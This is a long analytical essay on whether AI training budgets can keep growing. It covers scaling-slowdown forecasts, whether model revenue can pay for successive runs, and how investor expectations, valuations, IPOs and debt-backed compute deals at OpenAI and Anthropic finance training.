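Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the best-known recent case for a slowdown, in a series of essays on scaling. His premise, stated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), is that improvements in AI require exponentially more compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This follows from the exponent of 0.05 in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2²⁰, or about a million. If compute grows fivefold a year, a millionfold increase takes just under nine years, compared with about 34 years on a flat budget.

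In the February 2026 discussion thread, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". His reason was reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and software rewards correct answers. He estimated that developers could increase its compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and then roughly tenfold again, since GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford runs of that size.

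If reinforcement learning takes a tenth as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the compute for the whole run by only about 80%. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Developers have therefore been able to scale up reinforcement learning quickly without much larger budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it uses as much compute as pre-training. Ord's forecast is about progress in capabilities. He did not claim that budgets would stop growing in 2027, and he allowed that new ways of scaling might be found.

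Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, attach numbers to a slowdown. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR: the length of software task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

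Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* the training compute and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *E* is the compute researchers use for experiments. A higher *λ* means experiments yield more, and a higher *β* means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, the effect of more experiments has to exactly offset this growing difficulty, which happens when log *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as log *E*.

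If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, and *F* is a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute. For OpenAI, the horizon and R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. If the budget stayed flat while compute per dollar kept growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the horizon's doubling time in the model would therefore rise from seven months to about 21.

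Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after that. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the period of slower growth.

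To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where algorithms barely differ between models of the same family. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in the (mostly imputed) time horizons. It explained 95% after they corrected for Meta having trained its larger models on too little data for their size. Doubling training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%. However, the largest models fell somewhat below the line, and when they allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. They do not regard evidence from two families as decisive.

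The model also assumes a steady past trend, which is open to challenge. Astral Codex Ten dates a jump in the growth rate of time horizons to about 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation while answering. If time horizons can grow faster without faster growth in R&D compute, the two are less closely linked than the model requires. The forecast also depends on one company's spending plans as of autumn 2025.

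### Whether better algorithms could make up the difference

The most common reply to Ord is that algorithms will keep improving even if budgets don't grow. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, assumes that AI investment stays constant as a share of GDP while algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. Effective compute then grows 4.2 times a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. The post therefore predicts that immense gains in capabilities will continue.

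That would still be a marked slowdown. Effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year, and growth of 4.2 times a year is about half that pace on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms would have to improve about tenfold a year to make up the whole difference. Lohn and Musser argued in 2022 that researchers were already improving algorithms quickly, so compensating for slower compute growth would take even faster improvement.

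However, earlier forecasters did underestimate how fast algorithms improve. Lohn and Musser relied on the finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, had fallen 25-fold in six years. Cotra used a later version of the same data and lowered the rate further, to about 1.3-fold a year, noting that she had spent little time on it. Astral Codex Ten calls this the main error in her forecast and puts the actual rate near 3-fold a year. AlexNet's task had become easy, and the review argues that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be gained. A forecaster who concluded in 2020 that flat budgets would nearly halt AI progress would have been wrong because of algorithmic progress alone.

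It matters more whether algorithms would keep improving threefold a year on a flat budget. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. Under their second equation, if experimental compute grows 3.3-fold a year, algorithms improve about 3.1-fold a year, close to the usual estimate. If it grows only 1.49-fold, algorithms improve about 1.5-fold. Effective compute would then grow 2.2-fold a year, less than a third of today's pace on a logarithmic scale.

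CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, projected in 2024 that private companies alone could fund an increase in effective compute to about a million times GPT-4's. A millionfold increase would take about five years at the present pace, nine if budgets are flat and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and eighteen if algorithmic progress slows along with experiments.

The calculation treats compute as the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers count for about two thirds and compute for one third. Halving the growth of compute then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still enters the model directly, through training, and because staff numbers at OpenAI have grown only about 1.6 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues also point out that the same investors pay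 for researchers and chips, so hiring would probably slow along with chip purchases.

Their model assumes that AI systems do not do most of the research, a case in which their labour, not compute, would set the pace. Algorithms could then improve faster even on a flat budget, and the end of budget growth would matter much less. Whether that is possible depends on how far researchers can replace large experiments with smaller ones or with better judgement about which to run. If most efficiency gains appear only at large scale, as MIT FutureTech found, researchers have less room to do this.

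## The view that revenue from AI will pay for larger runs

Forecasts that training budgets will hit a ceiling assume that the money comes from a limited pool, such as a fixed share of GDP. AI developers reply that the money will come from their customers. On this view, each model earns more than it cost and the earnings help pay for a larger successor, so budgets can keep rising without investors having to trust in unproven returns. The argument depends on what counts as a model's cost and how soon its earnings arrive.

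### Each model as a separate business

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in an August 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint. In his example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also trains a successor for $1 billion, which earns $2 billion in 2025, when the next model costs $10 billion. The company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, although each model earns twice what it cost. It loses money because each year's accounts combine the revenue of a small old model with the cost of a large new one.

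Dubach, a blogger who quotes the interview, contrasts it with the usual worry that a company has no clear path to profit if each model earns too little to fund the next. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) attribute the same argument to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Amodei's budgets grow tenfold a year, much faster than any estimate for real training runs. The table uses growth of 3.5 times a year but keeps his assumption that a model earns twice its training cost in the year after it is trained. The company trains three models and then stops.

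| Year | Cost of the new run | Revenue from the previous run | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 billion | none | −$1.00 billion |
| 2 | $3.50 billion | $2.00 billion | −$1.50 billion |
| 3 | $12.25 billion | $7.00 billion | −$5.25 billion |
| 4 | none | $24.50 billion | +$24.50 billion |

By the end of the third year, the company has lost $7.75 billion. It recovers all of that in the fourth year and finishes $16.75 billion ahead, which is the sum of the profits on the three models.

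The third run accounts for 73% of total spending. If it earned less than $7.75 billion, or 63% of its cost, the company would lose money overall, even though the first two models each earned twice their cost. When budgets grow this fast, most of the spending is always on a model that has not yet earned anything, so profits from earlier models offer little protection against a loss. The profitable fourth year is also somewhat unrealistic, because a company that stopped training would soon lose customers to rivals with better models.

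### The condition for self-financing

Let *B* be the cost of a run, *m* the multiple of that cost that the run earns within a year, and *g* the yearly growth factor of budgets. A year after the run, the company has *m* × *B* to spend and the next run costs *g* × *B*:

shortfall = (g − m) × B

Revenue pays for the next run only if *m* is at least *g*, meaning that a run must earn at least its cost times the yearly growth factor of budgets within the year. In the example, the first run would have to earn $3.5 billion instead of $2 billion.

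A model is profitable whenever *m* is above 1, but if *m* is below *g*, the company still needs a growing amount of outside money each year. This money makes up a constant share of each new budget, 1 − *m*/*g*, which is 43% in the example and 80% in Amodei's version. If each run earns twice its cost, the revenue can pay for budgets that double every year, which is enough for training compute to grow about threefold a year.

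How soon a model earns revenue matters as much as how much it earns. If a company trained a new model every six months and each model earned twice its cost within those six months, revenue could pay for a fourfold increase in training spending each year.

Developers have to commit money even earlier than the formula assumes. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei weighs data-centre purchases against the company's tenfold yearly revenue growth and sees an over-optimistic forecast as a bankruptcy risk. For example, a company with $10 billion in revenue might expect $100 billion next year and order $60 billion of compute. If revenue grew only fivefold, to $50 billion, the compute bill alone would exceed revenue by $10 billion.

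### How large a run is worth its cost

Model-by-model accounting measures the average return on a run. An economist deciding how much to invest would look at the marginal return, which is what the last dollar added to the budget brings in. The simple model of demand for compute used earlier works here too, with the run budget *B* in place of the number of operations:

revenue = v × B^s

Here *v* is how much customers want AI at a given time, and *s*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly revenue responds to the size of the run. If *s* is 0.5 and a $1 billion run earns $2 billion, a $3.5 billion run in the same year would earn $3.7 billion. The larger run would still be profitable, but the extra $2.5 billion spent would add only $1.7 billion in revenue.

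Profit is highest at the budget where the last dollar spent earns back exactly one dollar, so s × v × B^(s − 1) = 1. Multiplying both sides by *B* and dividing by *s* shows that a run of that size earns 1/*s* times its cost. If *s* is 0.5, a developer that spends this amount on each model earns double its cost every time, whether or not demand is growing. Amodei's observation that models earn twice their cost is therefore not in itself a reason to spend more on the next one.

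Larger budgets are justified if *v* rises. The best budget is (s × v)^(1/(1 − s)), which grows with the square of *v* when *s* is 0.5. For the best budget to grow 3.5-fold a year, customers would have to pay 1.87 times as much each year for a model of the same size. The $3.5 billion run would then earn $7 billion, as in the table.

In that case every run is the right size and makes a profit, but the company still can't pay for the next one out of revenue, because 1/*s* is 2 while *g* is 3.5. A shortfall is therefore not evidence of overspending. Lenders or shareholders who believed the forecast of *v* would be willing to cover it. But *v* is next year's demand, which nobody has observed, and outsiders can't easily measure *s* either, because it can be high at one scale and close to zero at another.

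Some of the revenue a developer gains from a larger run comes from its rivals, and that gain disappears if they enlarge their runs too. Each company can then have good reason to spend more while the industry earns little from the increase.

### How long a model earns

Sevilla and his co-authors at Epoch AI tested the executives' claim on GPT-5. OpenAI's finances are not broken down by model, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computation to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of about 30% (90% interval 25% to 45%).

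R&D spending in the four months before GPT-5's release was an estimated $5 billion, so GPT-5's gross profit recovered about 40 cents of each dollar spent on development. At the top of the estimated margin range, it would have recovered 54 cents. OpenAI would have needed to sell GPT-5 for ten months at the same rate to cover the $5 billion. To finance growth in its compute spending, which Epoch AI estimates at threefold a year, or 1.44-fold in four months, OpenAI would have needed a gross profit of about $7 billion.

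Sevilla and colleagues call the calculation illustrative because research can't be cleanly assigned to one model. Some of the $5 billion probably also benefited later models, and OpenAI kept its customers when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5. Counting the whole company for 2025 avoids this problem. By their figures, OpenAI made about $4.3 billion in gross profit that year and spent about $15 billion on R&D, or 29 cents of gross profit per dollar of R&D.

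Competition kept GPT-5's time as flagship short. Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Releases have been at least as frequent since. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). But a developer can base several releases on one pre-training run, so the run can keep generating revenue after any one version is retired.

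Customers may also stay with a developer whose model is no longer the best. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months and argues that switching costs last longer. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which companies have built into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. On this account, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, narrow the gap in benchmark scores but do not replace that integration.

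Anthropic's sales support this view so far. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that for every $100 a group of customers paid a year earlier, the same group now pays about $900, even counting those who left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, thinks that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality, partly because OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Revenue still grew 47% that quarter, after growing 144% in the quarter before.

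However, the retention figure covers a year in which almost every customer was using more AI, so it gives little indication of what they would do in a weaker market. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its commitments to buy compute run for years.

### Serving costs, experiments and staff

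Revenue can pay for training only after the developer has paid for the computation that answers users' queries. The share of revenue left over varies widely between companies and depends on whether the cost of answering free users' queries is counted as a serving cost or as marketing.

| Company and period | Revenue left after serving paying customers | Revenue left after serving free users too |
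|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 66% | 33% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 12% | about 2% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | about 81% |

The OpenAI row is based on press reports that Sevilla and colleagues collected, and the Anthropic rows on estimates by Tom's Hardware, which put an upper limit on the cost of free access. OpenAI spends nearly half of its serving compute on free users, so its margin is low if that cost is included and respectable if it is not. The lower margin is the relevant one for self-financing, because OpenAI has to pay to serve those users.

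Some of the improvement in Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute may be temporary. Demand exceeded the capacity the company had booked, so it could fill its chips with paying work. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which Anthropic links to having bought the capacity so far ahead. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Its compute bill came to nearly $10 billion (You, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), and revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70.

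Counting experiments and staff changes the result more than counting serving costs does. If GPT-5's final run took about a tenth of R&D spending, as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, it cost around $0.5 billion of the $5 billion. The $2 billion in gross profit was then four times the cost of the final run, but less than half the cost of development. Amodei spoke of what a model costs to train, which could mean either the final run or all of development. The claim that models earn twice their cost can be true on the first reading and false on the second.

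The full cost is the right one for self-financing, because a developer can't make the next model without the experiments and the people. Nor is compute the whole of it. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, puts computation for all purposes at 57% to 70% of the total, which leaves 30% to 43% for staff and everything else. The condition then becomes:

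gross margin × revenue ≥ g × full development cost

If revenue is paying for a company's larger training runs, the company should be able to increase R&D spending without making an operating loss, since operating costs include the development of models that have not yet earned anything. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left, or 66% of its revenue, after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. It made an operating loss of $693 million, so its research, staff and administration must have cost about $11.4 billion. The remaining revenue covered 94% of those costs, up from about 1% a year earlier, even though the company's spending on compute had nearly quadrupled.

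Anthropic met the condition in the second quarter taken alone, with an operating profit of $974 million. It lost $567 million in the third, though the Hindustan Times notes that this was after a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without the charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

This is much better evidence for the developers' view than GPT-5 is. It comes from a regulatory filing instead of press reports, and it includes costs that model-by-model accounting tends to omit. But it covers only one company, in a year when its sales grew far faster than it had planned. Operating costs also include only compute that has already been delivered, and Anthropic's largest contracts are still to come. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay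 for them.

### What customers pay for capability

Revenue from a model also depends on how long its developer can charge the opening price. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year, with a range of 9 to 900 depending on the task. If a developer had to match a 50-fold yearly fall and sold the same number of tokens throughout, the model's lifetime revenue would equal only about three months of revenue at the opening price. With a ninefold fall, it would equal about five and a half months.

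Developers keep their revenue up by replacing their models, because many customers switch to better ones, as Demirer and colleagues found. This works only as long as developers keep improving what they sell, so the cost of those improvements should be counted in the accounts of every model.

Anthropic's recent Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and the company told investors that it had preserved its margins because serving had also become more efficient. At the lower price, customers must buy 1.67 times as many tasks to keep revenue the same. With a price elasticity of 1.1, in line with Demirer and colleagues' estimates, they would buy about 1.75 times as many, and revenue would rise by only 5%. Most revenue growth has to come from new uses and new customers. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that, across the industry, total spending by customers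 must keep rising even as the cost of AI falls.

Rivals' prices are hard to interpret because some are promotional. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model in early 2026, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* noted that this was 75% off the standard price of $3.48. An analyst who took the discounted price as the cost of serving such a model could be wrong by a factor of four.

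### AI that does paid work

The most ambitious version of the argument is that future AI products could do a large share of the work that people are now paid for, bringing in enough revenue to justify runs far larger than today's. Sevilla and colleagues note that many senior people at AI companies expect this, and that the resulting revenue could far exceed development costs even with thin margins and short-lived models.

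Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025. If AI did a tenth of that work and developers collected a tenth of its value, they would earn $400 billion a year. At Anthropic's 66% margin after serving, partner fees and marketing, $264 billion would remain for development. A tenth of that would pay for a $26 billion final run, about what the trend from Grok 4 reaches at the start of 2030 if costs grow 2.4 times a year. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, the run would cost $134 billion, and on the same assumptions AI would have to do half of all knowledge work to pay for it. These sums assume a single developer, and if four shared the market equally, each could spend only a quarter as much.

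The 10% that developers collect is the least certain of these numbers. If several companies sold AI that could do the same work as people, competition would push its price from the level of wages toward the cost of running the AI, and customers would keep most of the gain. Sevilla and colleagues answer that an industry with few sellers often earns high profits, and that companies can specialise, as Anthropic has done with programming.

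Even large potential revenue justifies a training run only if the run makes earning that revenue more likely. If success were worth $264 billion a year for three years, a $134 billion run would have to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points to pay for itself. A developer that could succeed later with better algorithms, or that expected a rival to succeed anyway, should expect a smaller gain from the run.

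Adoption also takes time. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, reported by Fortune, Amodei gave the example of the first COVID-19 vaccines, which took about a year and a half to distribute widely after scientists had developed them. If customers take that long to adopt a model that earns revenue for only a few months, the revenue would come from its successor, which the developer has to finance in the meantime.

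Cabot Wealth, an investment adviser, used the case studies in the prospectus to assess the wider market. It found the results impressive in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences but weak in the rest of the economy. The weak results are informative because companies choose their best examples for a prospectus. PitchBook sees a related risk in Anthropic's dependence on programming, where it estimates that the company receives 54% of business spending. If that market stopped growing before others developed, Anthropic would have fewer sources of revenue to pay for its next training run.

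## The view that budgets rest on investors' expectations

When revenue doesn't cover the next training run, investors fund the difference because of what they expect AI to earn later. On this view, growth in training budgets depends more on those expectations than on current sales or chip prices. Budgets can therefore outgrow revenue for years, but they can also stop growing because investors change their minds, even if the technology works as well as before.

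Investors have to put up far more than the budget of a training run. A 90-day run with a budget of $500 million needs a new cluster worth about $6.5 billion, which someone has to pay for, or commit to paying for, before the model exists.

### From a forecast to a cluster

Someone who buys shares in an AI developer buys a claim on its future profits. A simple estimate of what the whole company is worth today is:

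valuation = expected yearly profit × multiple ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here *t* is the number of years until the profit arrives, the multiple is what the stock market will then pay per dollar of yearly profit, and *r* is the yearly return that investors demand. Suppose investors expect a developer to earn $100 billion a year six years from now, at a multiple of 25, and demand 15% a year. The company is then worth about $1.08 trillion, even if it is losing money now. With no change in this year's sales, the valuation falls to about $820 billion if they instead expect that profit in eight years, or to about $840 billion if they demand 20% instead of 15%.

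The valuation determines how much money the company can raise:

money raised = share of the company sold × valuation after the round

OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion. A year later it raised $122 billion at $852 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*. It sold about 13% of the company the first time and 14% the second, so the amount raised tripled almost entirely because the valuation rose 2.8-fold. If owners are willing to sell only a seventh of their company each year, they can raise budgets this way only as fast as its valuation grows.

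Most developers rent their computing capacity under contracts that last for years, and a large bank balance helps persuade suppliers to build it. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Investors' money had therefore paid for few of its past training runs, and mainly gave suppliers a reason to believe that Anthropic could pay for future ones.

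If a new model sells well, it supports the forecast that led investors to fund it. Investors' expectations are therefore partly self-fulfilling, and this can also be true of low expectations, because a developer that can't raise money can't train the model that would have justified the investment.

### OpenAI from donations to a trillion-dollar price

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its backers pledged $1 billion but donated only about $130 million. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, because donations would not pay for the computation it wanted, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud, so part of the investment came back to Microsoft as sales. By October 2025 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and valued its stake at about $135 billion, and OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

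| Date | Money raised or sought | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | $1 billion pledged, about $130 million donated | none |
| July 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | not disclosed |
| January 2023 | $10 billion from Microsoft, by press reports | not disclosed |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| September 2026 | at least $30 billion sought | about $1.4 trillion sought |
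| November 2026 | about $11 billion in a first instalment | $1.25 trillion |

The valuations of 2025 and March 2026 include the new money, and the later ones exclude it.

OpenAI's fundraising that began in September 2026 went badly. Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, relays a Financial Times report that some investors resisted the $1.4 trillion valuation and that others were tired after putting large sums into AI companies. OpenAI lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in October. It closed the first instalment on 6 November, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار*, and gave investors more time to decide on the rest. It then cut its target to $20 billion. The new valuation is still 47% above March's, so investors have limited the rise but not yet reversed it.

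OpenAI also put off its stock-market listing until 2027. Altman said the company needed more time for safety work. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* instead attributes the delay to Anthropic's listing in November, but The Straits Times had already reported the delay in October.

Some of the new money may come with access to computing capacity. Funds from the United Arab Emirates were negotiating to co-lead the round, and Rai reports that the deal could give OpenAI the right of first refusal on new capacity that its partners develop there.

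### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic raised money more easily. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*. On 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

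The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the range the press had reported in October. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

Investors treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently, and one reason may be the difference in their losses. According to Financial Times figures relayed by Al Bayan, OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, against $567 million at Anthropic. If investors' expectations no longer depended on results at all, this difference should not have mattered so much. But some of the demand for Anthropic's shares may have had little to do with its financial results. An analyst at the research firm IPOX suggested in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2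 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) that some buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

### Who bears the cost

Founders, employees and venture funds hold shares, so they lose first if the forecast is wrong. Ordinary savers who bought Anthropic stock have been in the same position since November. Shareholders have no claim to repayment, and a fall in the share price does not by itself force a developer to stop anything.

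Cloud companies spend their own cash on data centres and chips because they expect a developer to rent them. Many also own part of the developer. In April 2026 Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion at once and the rest when Anthropic meets certain milestones. In return, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital, an investment firm.

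Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as revenue. Amazon's investment could pay for at most a quarter of Anthropic's purchases, and Anthropic must find the rest of the money elsewhere. The greater danger is that if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both the value of its Anthropic shares and one of its largest customers.

Lenders now supply much of the money for the hardware. Epoch AI traced how Anthropic's promise to lease Google's TPUs for five years turned into $34.5 billion of debt. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments go to the lenders. The lenders fall into three groups:

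| Amount lent | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes | before the $4.5 billion group |
| $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | before the $4.5 billion group |
| $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | last |

Broadcom earns money when Anthropic uses more TPUs. If Anthropic stops paying and a sale of the chips doesn't raise enough, Broadcom covers most of the shortfall for the first two groups. Five other companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build the data centres, and Google is guaranteeing part of the rent.

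Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit compute in the near term, since Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced this programme. But only 13% of the chip debt relies on Anthropic's credit without Broadcom's support, so the case is at least as clear evidence of lenders' trust in Broadcom and Google as of their trust in Anthropic. Epoch AI also published its analysis in August 2026, before AI shares fell that autumn.

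Chip makers have since taken on more risk. In October 2026 banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune, if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for. For example, if Anthropic defaulted while owing $40 billion and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

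Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can also cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, it rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price, which gives it about $118 in shares for each $100 of debt. The notes help Anthropic conserve cash, but they become more expensive when investors are likely to be losing confidence.

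A supplier's guarantee moves the risk but does not remove it. UA.News quotes Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, who warns that guarantees may make each lender safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Broadcom would have to pay when the chips were hardest to sell. Google's TPUs may be especially hard to lease again because fewer customers have software that runs on them than on Nvidia's GPUs.

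### The sceptics' case

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, gave the best-known version of this doubt in a 2024 essay. He took Nvidia's yearly revenue from data-centre chips, then about $150 billion, and doubled it because chips are half the cost of a data centre. He doubled it again because companies that sell AI services need a gross margin of about 50%. Customers would therefore have to spend $600 billion a year on AI to justify one year's purchases, and he found they were spending far less.

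The same calculation with Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026 gives about $1.7 trillion a year. Spreading customers' payments over the several years that chips work only postpones the problem. If chips last five years and purchases stay level, then after five years customers will be paying for a fifth of each of the last five years' purchases, which again comes to $1.7 trillion a year. The estimate is more open to objection if chips last longer than their owners assume, or if AI companies can operate on thinner margins.

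Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, doubted in June 2024 that AI would earn a return on the roughly $1 trillion that companies planned to invest. He argued that the internet replaced expensive ways of doing things with cheap ones from the start, whereas AI was an expensive way of doing cheap work. He also doubted that AI's cost would fall far enough, but that doubt looks much weaker now that the price of GPT-4's level of capability has fallen a thousandfold. His other argument, that AI must solve complex problems to pay for itself, is harder to dismiss because AI's strongest commercial results are still concentrated in a few fields such as programming.

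Financial authorities are more concerned with how the money is raised. In October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom to the boom of the late 1990s. He thought a bust would hurt shareholders but not the whole financial system, because the investment was not funded by debt.

That reassurance is weaker now. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers (cloud companies that run very large data centres, such as Amazon and Microsoft) to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England also estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to World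 Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, don't appear among a company's debts, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the company may have to pay.

The financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", in the Bank of England's words, so trouble in one market is more likely to spread to others (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, The Business Times). One week this November provided a mild test. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, and some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing. Other markets were little affected, and the same article reports that the main share indexes had fallen only about 4% to 6% in three months. The Bank fears that in a larger fall, investors might have to sell other assets, including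 government bonds, to cover their losses.

Borrowing on this scale may also raise interest rates around the world. That would raise *r* in the valuation formula and lower the price of every developer that hasn't yet made its profits.

### How a loss of confidence would reach a training run

A fall in valuations would first make new funding more expensive. Developers would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and lenders would ask for higher interest or stronger guarantees. Unsigned deals would shrink or disappear. Training runs already under way would continue, because the chips are in place and the developer has either paid for them or promised to.

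If new funding stopped at the end of 2026, Anthropic's largest runs might not be affected until late 2027 or the first half of 2028, because capacity is booked 12 to 18 months ahead. The company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Stopping a run on those chips would therefore save Anthropic almost nothing. If customers left, the chips that had served them would become available for training.

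Other contracts could end sooner. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March 2027. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments, which then stood at $895.4 billion, depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. If lenders withdrew, Anthropic would not get part of this capacity even if it still wanted it. The remaining 76% or so is close to an earlier Reuters figure, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, that about 80% of a $518 billion total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

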